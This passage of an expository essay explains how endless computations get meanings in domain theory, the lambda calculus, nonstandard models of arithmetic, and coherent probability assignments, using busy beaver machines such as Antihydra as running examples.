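The recursive definition amounts to fact = F(fact), so fact is a fixed point of F, a function that F leaves unchanged. We can find it by starting with f₀, the function that gives ⊥ for every input, and applying F repeatedly. Since 1 × ⊥ = ⊥, f₁ gives an answer only for 0. Then f₂(1) = 1 × f₁(0) = 1, f₃(2) = 2 × f₂(1) = 2, and f₄(3) = 3 × f₃(2) = 6.

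| | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₀ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| f₁ | 1 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| f₂ | 1 | 1 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| f₃ | 1 | 1 | 2 | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| f₄ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | ⊥ |

The function fₖ describes what the program returns if we allow at most k nested calls, counting the first one. The limit of the sequence is the factorial function. Because F is continuous, applying F to the limit gives the limit of f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, which is the same function, so the limit is a fixed point of F.

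The limit is also the least fixed point of F. If g is any fixed point of F, then f₀ ⊑ g, since f₀ is ⊥ everywhere. Because F is monotone, f₁ = F(f₀) ⊑ F(g) = g, then f₂ ⊑ g, and so on, so the limit is ⊑ g as well.

Choosing the least fixed point matters when there are several. Suppose the factorial program accepts negative integers. Given −1, it calls itself on −2, then −3, and never returns. The equation f(n) = n × f(n − 1) holds for negative n if f(n) is 0 for all of them, but it also holds if f(n) is ⊥ for all of them. The least fixed point gives ⊥, which matches what the program does.

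For the loop defined by loop(n) = loop(n), the operation F returns whatever function it receives. Every fₖ therefore equals f₀, so the loop has the value ⊥ for every input. The equation f(n) = f(n) + 1 now has a solution too, the function that is ⊥ everywhere, because ⊥ + 1 = ⊥.

Antihydra's three rules fit the same pattern when written as equations. Let h(a, b) be the outcome of running the machine from A(a, b). Then the rule for even b becomes h(a, b) = h(a + 2, 3b/2 + 2), and the halting rule becomes h(a, b) = "halted".

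The meaning of Antihydra is h(0, 4), where h is the least solution of these equations. Nobody knows whether this value is "halted" or ⊥. The approximations are runs with a limit on their length, and simulations have shown that the first 275 billion give ⊥ at (0, 4). A function that returns "halted" for every a and b would also satisfy all three equations, so the equations alone do not describe the machine.

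Least fixed points can also be used to prove that a program never halts. The argument that the least fixed point is ⊑ g still works if we know only that F(g) ⊑ g, so it is enough to find such a g that gives ⊥ at the starting configuration. The deciders for five-state machines in effect did this when they found a set of configurations that traps the machine. Let g give ⊥ inside that set and "halted" everywhere else. Each step from inside the set stays inside it, so F(g) is also ⊥ there. Outside the set, F(g) is either ⊥ or "halted", and both are ⊑ "halted".

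### How ⊥ spreads

A function is strict if it returns ⊥ whenever its input is ⊥. Addition is strict in both inputs, because a computer needs both numbers before it can add them. The instruction "if c then x else y" is strict in c, but not in x or y, because the computer evaluates only one of those two. This lets the factorial program stop. When n reaches 0, the program returns 1 without evaluating the branch in which it calls itself.

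A function that ignores its input and returns 7 can be strict or non-strict, depending on the language. If the language evaluates inputs before passing them to the function, the function is strict and maps ⊥ to ⊥. If the language evaluates inputs only when they are needed, the function is non-strict and maps ⊥ to 7.

Multiplication by zero leaves a similar choice. Since ⊥ ⊑ n, a monotone multiplication must satisfy 0 × ⊥ ⊑ 0 × n = 0, so 0 × ⊥ is either ⊥ or 0. There is no such choice for 2 × ⊥, which has to be ⊑ both 2 × 3 = 6 and 2 × 4 = 8, and only ⊥ is. Programmers can write multiplication in at least three ways:

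- Evaluate both inputs and then multiply. Then 0 × ⊥ and ⊥ × 0 are both ⊥.
- Evaluate the left input and return 0 at once if it is 0. Then 0 × ⊥ is 0, but ⊥ × 0 is ⊥.
- Run the two computations in alternation and return 0 as soon as either gives 0. Then both products are 0.

The school rule that 0 × x = 0 is therefore not always safe. A compiler that replaced 0 × x with 0 could turn a program that never halts into one that does.

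The same choice arises in logic. In 1938 Stephen Kleene introduced a three-valued logic for conditions that a computation may fail to settle. His "strong" tables give an answer whenever one input is enough to determine it. The order of the inputs makes no difference, and "not ⊥" is ⊥.

| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| false | false | false | false |
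| true | ⊥ | ⊥ | true |
| false | ⊥ | false | ⊥ |
| ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |

Kleene's "weak" tables give ⊥ whenever either input is ⊥. A program can follow the strong tables by alternating between the two computations. Most programming languages instead evaluate the left input first, so "false and ⊥" gives false, but "⊥ and false" never finishes.

These tables describe computations but work badly as a logic for statements. Let A be the result of a program that runs Antihydra and returns "true" if it halts. If Antihydra never halts, A is ⊥ and so is "A or not A", but the statement "Antihydra halts or it does not" is still true.

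Using ⊥ as a label for statements that are independent of ZF is just as unhelpful. Suppose C is such a statement. ZF proves "C or not C", but it doesn't prove "C or C", which is equivalent to C. Since C and "not C" would both be labeled ⊥, a table that uses only the labels must give the same result for both, the one for "⊥ or ⊥". That result can't be right for both, because the answer depends on how the two statements joined by "or" are related.

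### Why no program can test for ⊥

Suppose a function returned "yes" on ⊥ and "no" on every number. Since ⊥ ⊑ 5, monotonicity would require "yes" ⊑ "no", which is false because they are different complete answers. A program that computed this function would solve the halting problem. A weaker test that returns "yes" on ⊥ and never answers on a number also isn't monotone, because "yes" ⊑ ⊥ is false. But a function that returns "yes" on every number and ⊥ on ⊥ is monotone, and we can compute it by running the program and returning "yes" if it finishes.

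This is another form of the difference between verifiable and falsifiable statements. Domain theorists call a set of values open if finite information about any member is enough to confirm that it belongs to the set. The set of all numbers is open in the flat domain, but the set containing only ⊥ is not. Taylor (2003), in *Scott Domains in Abstract Stone Duality*, constructs the halting set as a subset of the natural numbers that is open but not closed. A closed set is one whose complement is open, so there is no corresponding general way to confirm that a program never halts.

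These definitions don't guarantee that a program's mathematical value matches what happens when a computer runs it. In 1977 Gordon Plotkin proved that the two do match for PCF, a small language with recursion. A PCF program that should output a number has the value ⊥ exactly when it never finishes. Deciding whether the value is ⊥ is therefore the halting problem again, so the theory gives every program a precise meaning without giving a general procedure for finding it.

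Domain theory lets us reason about a program without knowing whether it halts. If two programs have the same value, replacing one with the other inside any larger program doesn't change the larger program's value.

### Useful terms that never finish

In a language whose programs return numbers, all endless runs can share the value ⊥. The lambda calculus needs more care because its terms are functions, and some are useful even though reducing them on their own never ends.

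Self-application was another obstacle. In ordinary set theory a function can't be one of its own inputs, so it was unclear what λx[xx] could stand for. Scott (1993) recalls writing a report in 1969 that argued against untyped lambda calculi, which don't restrict which terms can be inputs to which. That November, Scott saw what monotone continuous functions could do. Scott (1970) announced the first mathematical model of the lambda calculus in *Outline of a Mathematical Theory of Computation*.

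The obvious way to use ⊥ in such a model is to assign it to every term without a normal form. *Genericity Through Stratification* (Arrial, Guerrieri and Kesner, 2024) lists conditions that any assignment of meanings should meet. Reducing a term should not change its meaning, and neither should replacing part of it with a term that means the same as that part. The assignment should also be consistent, which here means that not all terms have the same meaning.

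Giving ⊥ to every term without a normal form fails the last condition. With ω again standing for λx[xx], let M(r) be λy[y r (ωω)] for any term r. This function applies its input y first to r and then to ωω. M(r) has no normal form, because ωω stays inside it as long as y is unspecified. So for any terms t and u, M(t) and M(u) would both mean ⊥. Let K be λx[λy[x]], the function that returns its first input and discards its second. M(t)K reduces to K t (ωω) and then to t, and M(u)K likewise reduces to u. Any two terms would therefore have the same meaning.

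In *Barendregt's Theory of the λ-Calculus, Refreshed and Formalized*, Lancelot, Accattoli and Vemclefs checked a close variant of this argument with a proof assistant. The argument works because the endless part of M(r) is only an input, which a suitable function can discard.

A fixed-point combinator is an even clearer example of a useful term without a normal form. Take

Y = λf[(λx[f(xx)])(λx[f(xx)])].

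Y applied to any function g reduces to the term G = (λx[g(xx)])(λx[g(xx)]). One more step turns G into g(G), so G is a fixed point of g. If g is the factorial operation F, then G computes factorials. G produces another copy of F for each recursive call, and is no longer used once the argument n reaches 0. Reducing Y on its own never ends, since it produces f(f(f(…))). But it would be a mistake to treat Y as equal to ωω, because the lambda calculus has no built-in recursion and expresses recursive functions with terms like Y.

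### Solvable and unsolvable terms

In the 1970s Christopher Wadsworth and Henk Barendregt found a better class of terms to call meaningless, the unsolvable terms. A term is solvable if it reduces to the identity function I = λx[x] when we give it suitable inputs, and unsolvable otherwise. We may also replace any unspecified variables in the term with terms of our choice.

Y is solvable because applying it to the function that ignores its input and returns I gives I. The looping term ωω is unsolvable because it keeps reducing to itself forever, no matter what inputs follow it.

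Wadsworth also proved that head reduction, a restricted kind of reduction, ends if and only if the term is solvable. Head reduction works only on the function at the front of a term and leaves its inputs alone. It stops when a variable is at the front. For Y, one step gives a term of the form λf[f(…)], with f at the front, so it stops there.

| Term | Has a normal form? | Solvable? |
|---|---|---|
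| I = λx[x] | yes | yes |
| M(I) = λy[y I (ωω)] | no | yes |
| Y | no | yes |
| ωω | no | no |
| λx[ωω] | no | no |

The genericity lemma supports this choice. Let C[u] be a term that contains u, and let C[t] be the same term with t in place of u. If u is unsolvable and C[u] reduces to a normal form, then C[t] reduces to the same normal form for every term t. So if a program with a meaningless part gives a result, it gives the same result with anything else in that place.

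For example, K a (ωω) reduces to a, and it still does if we replace ωω with any other term. The evaluation can't have depended on ωω, because if it had required a result from ωω, it would never have finished. Arrial and colleagues prove that, in the version of the calculus they use, even the number of steps stays the same.

The lemma resembles monotonicity. Since ⊥ ⊑ t, a monotone C satisfies C[⊥] ⊑ C[t]. If C[⊥] is a complete answer, C[t] must therefore be the same answer.

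Genericity also shows that we can consistently equate all unsolvable terms. The proof needs only a simpler version of the lemma: if u is unsolvable and C[u] is solvable, then C[t] is solvable for every t. Takahashi's *A simple proof of the genericity lemma* (1994) gives a short direct proof of this version. Call two terms equivalent if replacing one with the other never changes whether the surrounding term is solvable. If t and u are both unsolvable, the lemma implies that C[t] is solvable exactly when C[u] is, so all unsolvable terms are equivalent. But I is solvable and ωω is not, so they are not equivalent. The theory that equates equivalent terms is consistent because it does not equate these two.

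A consistent theory that equates all unsolvable terms can equate t and u only if, for every context C, C[t] and C[u] are both solvable or both unsolvable. Suppose it equated t and u even though some C makes C[t] solvable and C[u] unsolvable. With suitable inputs, C[t] reduces to I, while C[u] with the same inputs remains unsolvable, so the theory would equate I with ωω. Applying both to an arbitrary term r would then equate r with ωωr. Since ωωr is also unsolvable, it equals ωω, so every term would equal ωω and the theory would be inconsistent.

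Scott's model of the lambda calculus reaches exactly this limit. Mazza (2009) recounts in *Observational Equivalence and Full Abstraction in the Symmetric Interaction Combinators* that Wadsworth proved two terms have the same value in the model exactly when they are equivalent in the sense above. All unsolvable terms have the value ⊥ in the model, but Y does not. There is still no mechanical way to sort the terms. *A Formalization of Abstract Rewriting in Agda* (2026) describes the theories based on equating unsolvable terms as undecidable.

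### When inputs must be evaluated first

Many programming languages evaluate an input before passing it to a function, a rule called call-by-value. This changes which inputs a function can safely discard. The function λy[I] discards its input and returns I. In the ordinary lambda calculus, applying it to either ωω or λx[ωω] gives I. Under call-by-value, applying it to ωω never finishes, because ωω has to be evaluated first. Applying it to λx[ωω] still gives I, because λx[ωω] is already a function and needs no further evaluation until something applies it.

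A call-by-value theory should therefore not treat λx[ωω] as meaningless. The most direct translation of solvability does treat it as meaningless, because λx[ωω] still can't be made to produce I. Researchers already knew that equating all the terms that are unsolvable under this translation is inconsistent.

Arrial and colleagues instead call a term meaningful ("scrutable" in the earlier literature) if suitable inputs turn it into some value, which can be any function or variable. By this test λx[ωω] is meaningful and ωω is not. They proved the genericity lemma for inscrutable terms, which had been an open problem, and gave the first direct proof that equating all such terms is consistent. *Meaningfulness and Genericity in a Subsuming Framework* (Kesner, Arrial and Guerrieri, 2024) obtains the results for both kinds of evaluation from a single calculus. The calculus has one marker that freezes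 part of a term and another that releases it, and the placement of these markers determines the kind of evaluation.

García-Pérez and Nogueira (2016), in *No Solvable Lambda-Value Term Left Behind*, redefined solvability for call-by-value and sorted the unsolvable terms by how many inputs they accept. Their theory equates two unsolvable terms only if they accept the same number, and their version of the genericity lemma restricts replacements accordingly.

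Whether a term that never finishes evaluating is meaningless depends on what the surrounding program can do with it. A busy beaver machine starts on a blank tape and has no surrounding program, so if it never halts, its value is ⊥.

### Programs that toss coins

Domain theory can also give a meaning to programs that make random choices. Claire Jones and Gordon Plotkin developed the standard construction, the probabilistic powerdomain, in 1989. In this construction, a program's value is a distribution over a domain. For example, if a program tosses a fair coin, returns 0 on heads and loops forever on tails, its value assigns probability 1/2 to 0 and 1/2 to ⊥.

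Formally, the distribution is a valuation. *Commutative Monads for Probabilistic Programming Languages* (2021) defines a valuation ν as a function that assigns each open set a number between 0 and 1 and meets three conditions. The empty set gets 0. For any open sets U and V, ν(U) + ν(V) = ν(U ∪ V) + ν(U ∩ V). If a growing family of open sets has union U, their probabilities approach ν(U). Only open sets have probabilities, so a valuation directly describes events that someone could observe, such as "the program returns 0".

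In this definition the total can be less than 1, and the difference is the probability that the program never returns a value. *A Cartesian Closed Category for Random Variables* (2024) mostly uses valuations whose total is exactly 1, which assign the remaining probability to ⊥. On a flat domain the two conventions carry the same information.

One valuation is below another if the probability it gives each open set is less than or equal to the probability the other gives it. So as the approximations to a random program improve, probability moves from ⊥ to ordinary values and never back.

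Consider a program P that tosses a coin, stops on heads, and on tails runs P three more times before stopping. If p is the probability that P eventually stops, then

p = ½ + ½p³.

This equation has two solutions between 0 and 1, which are 1 and (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618. The domain-theoretic solution is the smaller one. Starting from 0 and applying the right-hand side repeatedly gives 0.5, 0.5625, 0.589, 0.602 and so on, approaching 0.618. The remaining probability of 0.382 stays on ⊥, and anyone who must base a decision on the program's output needs a rule for handling it.

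The answer is the same as the random-walk estimate for Antihydra at the start of its run, because the number of runs of P still to finish falls by 1 on heads and rises by 2 on tails, just as Antihydra's counter does in the coin model.

These distributions are hard to combine with functions that take other functions as inputs. *QRB-Domains and the Probabilistic Powerdomain* (2012) calls the construction of distributions over a domain elusive and warns that natural intuitions about it are often wrong. Achim Jung and Regina Tix studied the problem of finding a class of well-behaved domains where the functions between any two members form another member, and so do the distributions over any member. *Finite-valuation approximable structures* (2026) presents a solution to this Jung–Tix problem.

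### Credences do not fit the order

The probability of 0.618 for P comes from coins that the program itself tosses. Antihydra tosses none, so its value is definitely "halted" or definitely ⊥. If ZF is consistent and Antihydra never halts, then `while true: continue`, Antihydra and the machine that searches ZF for a contradiction all have the value ⊥. We have stronger grounds for believing that some of these machines never halt than others, but the value ⊥ doesn't include the strength of those grounds or the probability that each machine halts.

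A distribution over "halted" and ⊥ can express a credence, such as 3% on "halted" and 97% on ⊥. But the approximations that domain theory uses do not work as credences, because ⊥ means "no answer yet" in an approximation and "no answer ever" in the final value. For example, if a program halts after a million steps, every approximation that allows fewer steps puts all the probability on ⊥. Read as a credence, that would be certainty that the program never halts.

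Evidence can also move probability from "halted" to ⊥, which the order in domain theory never allows when an approximation improves. For example, the coin model's probability that Antihydra halts fell from 0.618 to about 0.03 after the machine's first three rule steps.

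## Nonstandard models: letting the computation end at an infinite step

Domain theory gives every endless run the value ⊥. Another approach is to let the run continue past all the ordinary numbers and look for a result there. The axioms of PA allow this because they also hold in systems that contain numbers larger than every ordinary one. Logicians call these systems nonstandard models. Thoralf Skolem constructed the first ones in the 1930s.

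### Building a model with extra numbers

PA is a first-order theory, which means that "for every" and "there is" range over numbers, not sets of numbers. First-order theories obey the compactness theorem: if every finite part of a set of axioms has a model, then so does the whole set. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, and since those axioms have a model, no such proof exists. The whole set is therefore consistent, and by Gödel's completeness theorem every consistent first-order theory has a model.

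Hermes and Kirst (2023), in *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory*, describe the usual construction:

1. Add a new symbol c to the language of PA, with the axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2 and so on.
2. Take any finite number of these axioms. They rule out only finitely many values of c, so the ordinary numbers satisfy them if c stands for a large enough number.
3. By compactness, all the axioms together have a model. In that model, c differs from every ordinary number.

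PA proves that the only numbers below 5 are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it proves the same kind of statement for every other ordinary number. So c must be larger than every ordinary number.

Every number except 0 has a predecessor, so the model contains c − n as well as c + n for every ordinary n. Together these numbers form a block ordered like the integers. The number 2c lies in a higher block, because it is larger than c + n for every ordinary n. Half of c, rounded down, lies in a lower block, and 3c/2, rounded down, lies in a block between those of c and 2c. In the same way, there is no lowest or highest block, and there is always another block between any two. *Nonstandard free groups* (2026) notes that every countable nonstandard model consists of the ordinary numbers followed by one copy of the integers for each fraction, with the copies in the same order as the fractions.

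These models still satisfy PA's induction axioms, one for each formula: if the formula is true of 0, and true of n + 1 whenever it is true of n, then it is true of every number in the model. So no formula of arithmetic can be true of exactly the ordinary numbers, since it would meet both conditions and yet be false of c. Therefore any formula true of all the ordinary numbers is also true of some nonstandard number, a principle called overspill.

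### Halting at a nonstandard step

PA proves that the sum 0 + 1 + … + n exists for every n. As Hermes and Kirst point out, a nonstandard model must therefore contain the sum 0 + 1 + … + c, whose terms include every ordinary number. This sum equals c(c + 1)/2.

A machine's run continues past the ordinary numbers in the same way. If a program adds 1 to a counter at every step, the counter shows c after c steps. There is no first infinite step, because whenever step c is infinite, step c − 1 is too.

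"This machine halts" means that there is a number t such that the machine halts after t steps. In a nonstandard model of PA, t can be nonstandard. But every model agrees with the actual run at every ordinary step, because PA can prove by calculation what happens at that step. So a machine that actually runs forever can halt in a model only at a nonstandard step. Such a model exists if and only if PA cannot prove that the machine never halts.

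| Program | Actual run | Run in nonstandard models |
|---|---|---|
| A machine that halts after 107 steps | Halts | Halts after 107 steps in all of them |
| `while true: continue` | Never halts | Never halts in any of them |
| The machine that searches ZF for a contradiction | Never halts, if ZF is consistent | If ZF is consistent, halts in some and not in others |
| Antihydra | Almost certainly never halts | If it never halts, halts in some of them unless PA can prove that it never halts |

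The plain loop gains nothing from the extra steps, since PA proves by induction that it is still looping at step c.

By contrast, if ZF is consistent, it can't prove that the ZF machine never halts, and neither can PA, because ZF proves everything that PA does. So PA remains consistent when we add the axiom "this machine halts", and the enlarged theory has a model. In that model, the machine finds a string that passes its test for a proof of 0 = 1. The string must have a nonstandard number of symbols, because the real machine tests every string of ordinary length and none is a proof of 0 = 1. A proof has to be finite, so the string is not really a proof.

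When the corresponding machine searches PA, the faulty "proof" it finds must use an "axiom" that comes later in the list than every actual axiom of PA, such as an induction axiom for a formula with infinitely many symbols. This follows from a theorem that Andrzej Mostowski published in 1952, which Hamkins (2018) uses in *The modal logic of arithmetic potentialism and the universal algorithm*. The theorem implies that PA proves the consistency of every finite part of its own axioms, so no model of PA can contain a proof of 0 = 1 from the first k axioms, for any ordinary k.

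### A program whose output depends on the model

An endless program can behave differently in different nonstandard models. This casts doubt on the idea that these models give the program a value, since we would expect such a value to depend only on the program. The ZF machine, for example, halts in some models and not in others. A theorem that W. Hugh Woodin published in 2011 shows that the behavior can vary much more widely. A single program prints nothing when run on the ordinary numbers, but for any finite list of numbers, it prints exactly that list in some nonstandard model.

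Hamkins gives a short proof. The program works in stages and can refer to its own code. At the first stage, it searches for a list s and a proof from the axioms of PA that the program does not print exactly s at this stage and nothing afterward. If it finds them, it prints s anyway and moves on to the next stage. Later stages work in the same way, but each must use a shorter initial part of the list of axioms than the stage before. The length can't keep decreasing forever, so only finitely many stages succeed.

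On the ordinary numbers, no stage succeeds. If any did, there would be a last successful stage, at which the program printed some list s and then nothing more. The program would have printed s because it had found a proof in PA that this would not happen. But PA proves only true statements about the ordinary numbers, so no such proof exists.

Since the first stage never succeeds, PA does not prove, for any given list such as 3, 1, 4, that the program fails to print exactly that list at that stage. We can therefore consistently add the axiom that it does print exactly this list, and the resulting theory has a model.

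If the program prints 3, 1, 4 in one model, we can choose any continuation of that list and find a larger model, with new numbers only above the old ones, in which the program prints the extended list. This works because every successful stage in a nonstandard model uses a nonstandard number of axioms, so the next stage can use fewer and still include all the actual axioms of PA. Woodin proved the extension result for countable models, and Rasmus Blanck and Ali Enayat generalized it to all models. They also showed that their version of the program prints something exactly in those models where PA is inconsistent.

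For any infinite sequence, there is a model in which the program prints the whole sequence and then continues. In one model it prints the busy beaver values S(1), S(2), S(3) and so on, which no algorithm can compute. *A recursive function coding number-theoretic functions* (2022) calls the slogan "every function is computable" an entertaining consequence of Woodin's theorem, but points out that the machine never halts and so does not compute any function in the usual sense. We can't learn S(n) from the program, because in another model it prints each of these values plus 1, and we would need to know the values already to choose the right model.

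We can turn this into a statement about halting. For each ordinary number k, let the program Wₖ run Woodin's program and halt if k appears in the output. None of these programs actually halts. But Hamkins shows that PA is consistent with any pattern of numbers appearing or not appearing, so for any set of these programs there is a model of PA in which exactly those Wₖ halt.

We also can't avoid an arbitrary choice by picking a model in which every program that could halt does halt, because no such model exists. For example, one program might halt if the first number printed is 17, and another if it is 18. Each halts in some model, but they can't both halt in the same one. The result at a nonstandard step therefore depends on which model we choose, and the program gives us no reason to choose one over another.

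### Tennenbaum's theorem

A reasoner who had chosen a nonstandard model would still have to calculate in it, by labelling its elements with ordinary numbers and finding programs that add and multiply the labels. Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that neither addition nor multiplication is computable in any nonstandard model of PA (as stated in Maia 2026, *Escaping Tennenbaum's Theorem and a Strong Jump Inversion Theorem*). *Tennenbaum-like theorems for cohesive powers* (2026) notes that the theorem also covers nonstandard models of a much weaker theory, which has induction only for formulas whose quantifiers have an upper limit.

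Hermes and Kirst give a proof that resembles the one for the halting problem. For a version about addition, suppose we had a labelling and a program that adds labels.

1. We could test whether an ordinary prime p divides an element x. Search for an element q and a remainder r from 0 to p − 1 such that adding p copies of q and then r gives x. PA proves that q and r exist and that only one remainder works, so the search ends, and p divides x if r is 0.
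2. Let D be the set of ordinary numbers n such that the nth prime does not divide the element with label n. By step 1, a program can decide which numbers are in D.
3. Some element e is divisible by the nth prime exactly when n is in D, for every ordinary n. To get a number that works for all n up to an ordinary limit, we multiply the right primes together. By overspill, some number also works up to a nonstandard limit, and so for every ordinary n.
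4. Let m be the label of e. By step 3, the mth prime divides e exactly when m is in D. But by the definition of D, m is in D exactly when the mth prime does not divide e. This is a contradiction.

So a reasoner can't find out what a machine does at a nonstandard step by calculating the run. The reasoner can still add an axiom such as "this machine halts" to PA and prove consequences from it, but that is ordinary reasoning from an assumption. A device that solved the halting problem would be enough to compute a nonstandard model, but anyone who had one could use it to check directly whether the machine halts.

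Tennenbaum's theorem depends on treating addition and multiplication as the basic operations. Pakhomov (2022), in *How to escape Tennenbaum's theorem*, constructed a theory that uses a different basic relation and has a computable nonstandard model. The theory is equivalent to PA in the sense that each can define the other's basic notions. Maia extended this to PA with all true Π1 statements added, and did the same for every higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy. In such a model, a program halts only if it really does. But this is little help to a reasoner, because addition in the model is still not computable. Recovering it from the new relation involves checking conditions on infinitely many elements.

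### Do only the ordinary numbers count?

A natural reply to Woodin's theorem is that the program prints nothing, because a "run" with a nonstandard number of steps is not a run of the program. Cheng (2026), in *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism*, describes the realist position behind this reply. According to realists, our conception of the natural numbers is clear enough to give every statement about them a definite truth value. On this view, if a statement is independent of PA, we can extend PA with the statement or with its negation, but only one of these extensions is correct.

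First-order axioms cannot rule out nonstandard numbers. In first-order arithmetic, we can only express "every number can be reached from 0 by adding 1 finitely many times" by replacing "finitely many times" with "n times, for some number n", and in a nonstandard model c is such a number. Even if we take every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom, the compactness argument still produces a nonstandard model.

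A list of all true sentences of arithmetic would settle which programs halt, even though some nonstandard models also satisfy it. If a program never halts, the statement that it never halts is on the list, so it holds in every model that satisfies the list. But no algorithm can produce this list.

By Tennenbaum's theorem, the ordinary numbers are the only model of PA whose addition is computable, which suggests another way to identify them. But "computable" means that a program gives each answer after finitely many steps, so someone who doubts that we have a definite idea of "finitely many" will have the same doubt about "computable".

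At the other extreme, Cheng considers a radical pluralist who accepts every consistent theory of arithmetic as legitimate, including PA plus "PA is inconsistent". Cheng argues that we have good reasons to prefer PA plus "PA is consistent". The rival theory proves its own inconsistency, and it proves the false statement that a search for a contradiction in PA will succeed. Cheng concedes that calling this statement false assumes the ordinary numbers, so this argument won't persuade the pluralist. Cheng also argues that adding "PA is consistent" makes PA stronger, whereas PA can already interpret the rival theory. For some other independent statements, the known proofs need very strong axioms about infinite sets, and Cheng thinks the case for choosing between such a statement and its negation then depends on how well we can justify those axioms.

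For someone waiting for a machine's output, a more practical reason to reject the rival theory is that halting at a nonstandard step never delivers a usable result. The theory proves that the search will end, but for each ordinary number t it also proves that the search will not end within t steps.

### Second-order logic

Second-order logic allows "for every" to range over sets of numbers as well as numbers. We can then replace PA's many induction axioms with a single one: any set that contains 0, and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n, contains every number. The ordinary numbers form such a set, so there are no other numbers.

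Richard Dedekind used axioms of this kind in the nineteenth century to characterise the natural numbers. Any two systems that satisfy them have the same structure, because we can match the zero of one with the zero of the other, then match their successors, and so on.

With second-order logic, we lose a complete method of proof. Väänänen (2026), in *Second order logic and Set Theory Redux*, recounts that Gödel pointed out in 1930 that no computable system of axioms and rules captures second-order logic. Every true sentence of arithmetic follows from the second-order axioms, so a complete computable proof system would let us list all the truths of arithmetic, which is impossible. If the ZF machine never halts, the second-order axioms imply this, but they don't give us a general method for discovering such facts.

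The argument also requires "every set" to cover all sets. In Leon Henkin's interpretation of second-order logic, the quantifiers may range over only some of them. If the set of ordinary numbers is left out, the model can again contain nonstandard numbers. *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* (2025) discusses the objection that the argument is circular, because someone who doubts that there is a unique intended model of arithmetic should doubt even more that there is a unique collection of all sets of numbers.

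Charles Parsons's version of the result avoids this assumption. According to *Structure and Categoricity* (2015), this version can be proved in a formal system without saying what the second-order quantifiers range over. Suppose two people each have a system of numbers, and each accepts induction for statements that use the other's vocabulary. They can then prove that their systems match, so they can't consistently disagree about whether a given machine halts.

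This shows that they agree, but not that they are both talking about the ordinary numbers. *Tracing Internal Categoricity* (2020) proves a first-order version and notes that the model containing both systems may itself be nonstandard. Cheng adds that a pluralist can refuse to combine the two vocabularies.

### The ω-rule

The ω-rule changes what counts as a proof by letting us conclude that a statement is true of every number once we have proved it for each of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. With this rule, PA proves every true sentence of arithmetic. For example, if a machine never halts, we can prove "it has not halted after t steps" for each t by calculation, and the rule then lets us conclude "it never halts".

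Some nonstandard models remain under the rule, since even the set of all true sentences has them. The rule settles which programs halt, but only through proofs with infinitely many premises, which nobody can write out.

We can sometimes describe an infinite proof with a finite program that produces any part of it on request. *Completeness of the primitive recursive ω-rule* (2021) studies proofs that can be described by programs of a simple kind that always finish. Every truth of arithmetic has such a proof.

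The remaining problem is to tell which descriptions are correct. For Antihydra, we can already write a program that takes a number t, simulates t steps, and produces a proof that the machine has not halted by then. If Antihydra never halts, this program describes a valid infinite proof of that fact. If Antihydra does halt, the program fails at some t. Checking the description is therefore the same problem as finding out whether Antihydra halts.

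A reasoner who can't tell which model is right could instead assign probabilities to the models. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) describes this as uncertainty about which of them is the "true" natural numbers.

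## Spreading probability over the ways a theory could be completed

If a reasoner divides probability among the models of PA, their credence in a statement is the total probability of the models in which it holds. Credences of this kind are exactly those that obey two simple rules.

### Coherence

Credences are coherent with a theory, in the definition of Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, if they meet two conditions:

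- Every theorem of the theory has credence 1.
- If the theory proves that A and B are not both true, the credence in "A or B" is the credence in A plus the credence in B.

It also follows that the credences in A and "not A" add up to 1, and that if the theory proves that A implies B, the credence in A is no higher than the credence in B. For example, PA proves that a contradiction in PA would lead to a contradiction in ZF. A coherent reasoner therefore considers the machine that searches PA for a contradiction no more likely to halt than the machine that searches ZF for one.

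In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman proved a theorem connecting these rules to models. As Yuan states it, credences are coherent with a theory if and only if there is a probability distribution over the theory's models such that each sentence's credence equals the probability that the sentence holds in a model drawn from it.

Any distribution over models gives coherent credences, because theorems hold in every model and two sentences that exclude each other never hold in the same model. Conversely, any coherent credences come from a distribution over models. To construct one, we list all the sentences of the language. We accept the first sentence with probability equal to its credence, and otherwise accept its negation. We do the same with the second sentence, using its conditional credence given the first choice, and so on through the list. Any combination that the theory refutes has credence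 0, so with probability 1 every finite set of accepted sentences is consistent with the theory. By compactness, the theory and all the accepted sentences then have a model in common.

This procedure produces a completion of the theory, which is a consistent set of sentences that includes the theory and, for every sentence, either the sentence or its negation. Several models can share a completion, and coherent credences determine only the probabilities of completions, not those of individual models.

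| Program | Credence in halting that is coherent with PA |
|---|---|
| A machine that halts after 107 steps | 1 |
| `while true: continue` | 0 |
| The machine that searches ZF for a contradiction | Any number from 0 to 1, if ZF is consistent |
| Antihydra | 1 if it halts, 0 if PA proves that it never halts, and otherwise any number from 0 to 1 |

You can get a credence of 0.3 that the ZF machine halts by giving probability 0.3 to a model in which it halts and 0.7 to one in which it doesn't. Every pattern of halting among the programs Wₖ built from Woodin's theorem occurs in some model of PA, so you can coherently treat whether each one halts as an independent fair coin toss.

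A coherent reasoner can still learn something that PA doesn't prove. In Yuan's example, someone who accepts PA comes to believe that PA is consistent, then drops the models in which PA is inconsistent and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

Coherence rules out uncertainty about calculations. Yuan's example is the 10^100th digit of π. Most people would give each digit a credence of about 1/10, but PA proves which digit it is, so a coherent reasoner is certain of it. Similarly, a credence of 3% that Antihydra halts is coherent with PA only if PA can't settle the question. Garrabrant and colleagues describe coherent credences as what a reasoner could reach after thinking forever.

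### Choosing the weights

Since coherence allows so many answers for independent statements, researchers have looked for natural ways to choose one. In 2012 the computer scientist Abram Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability*, proposed building a theory at random. Adapted to PA, the process works as follows:

1. Draw a sentence at random, with short sentences more likely than long ones.
2. Discard it if it contradicts PA and the sentences kept so far. Otherwise keep it.
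3. Repeat forever.

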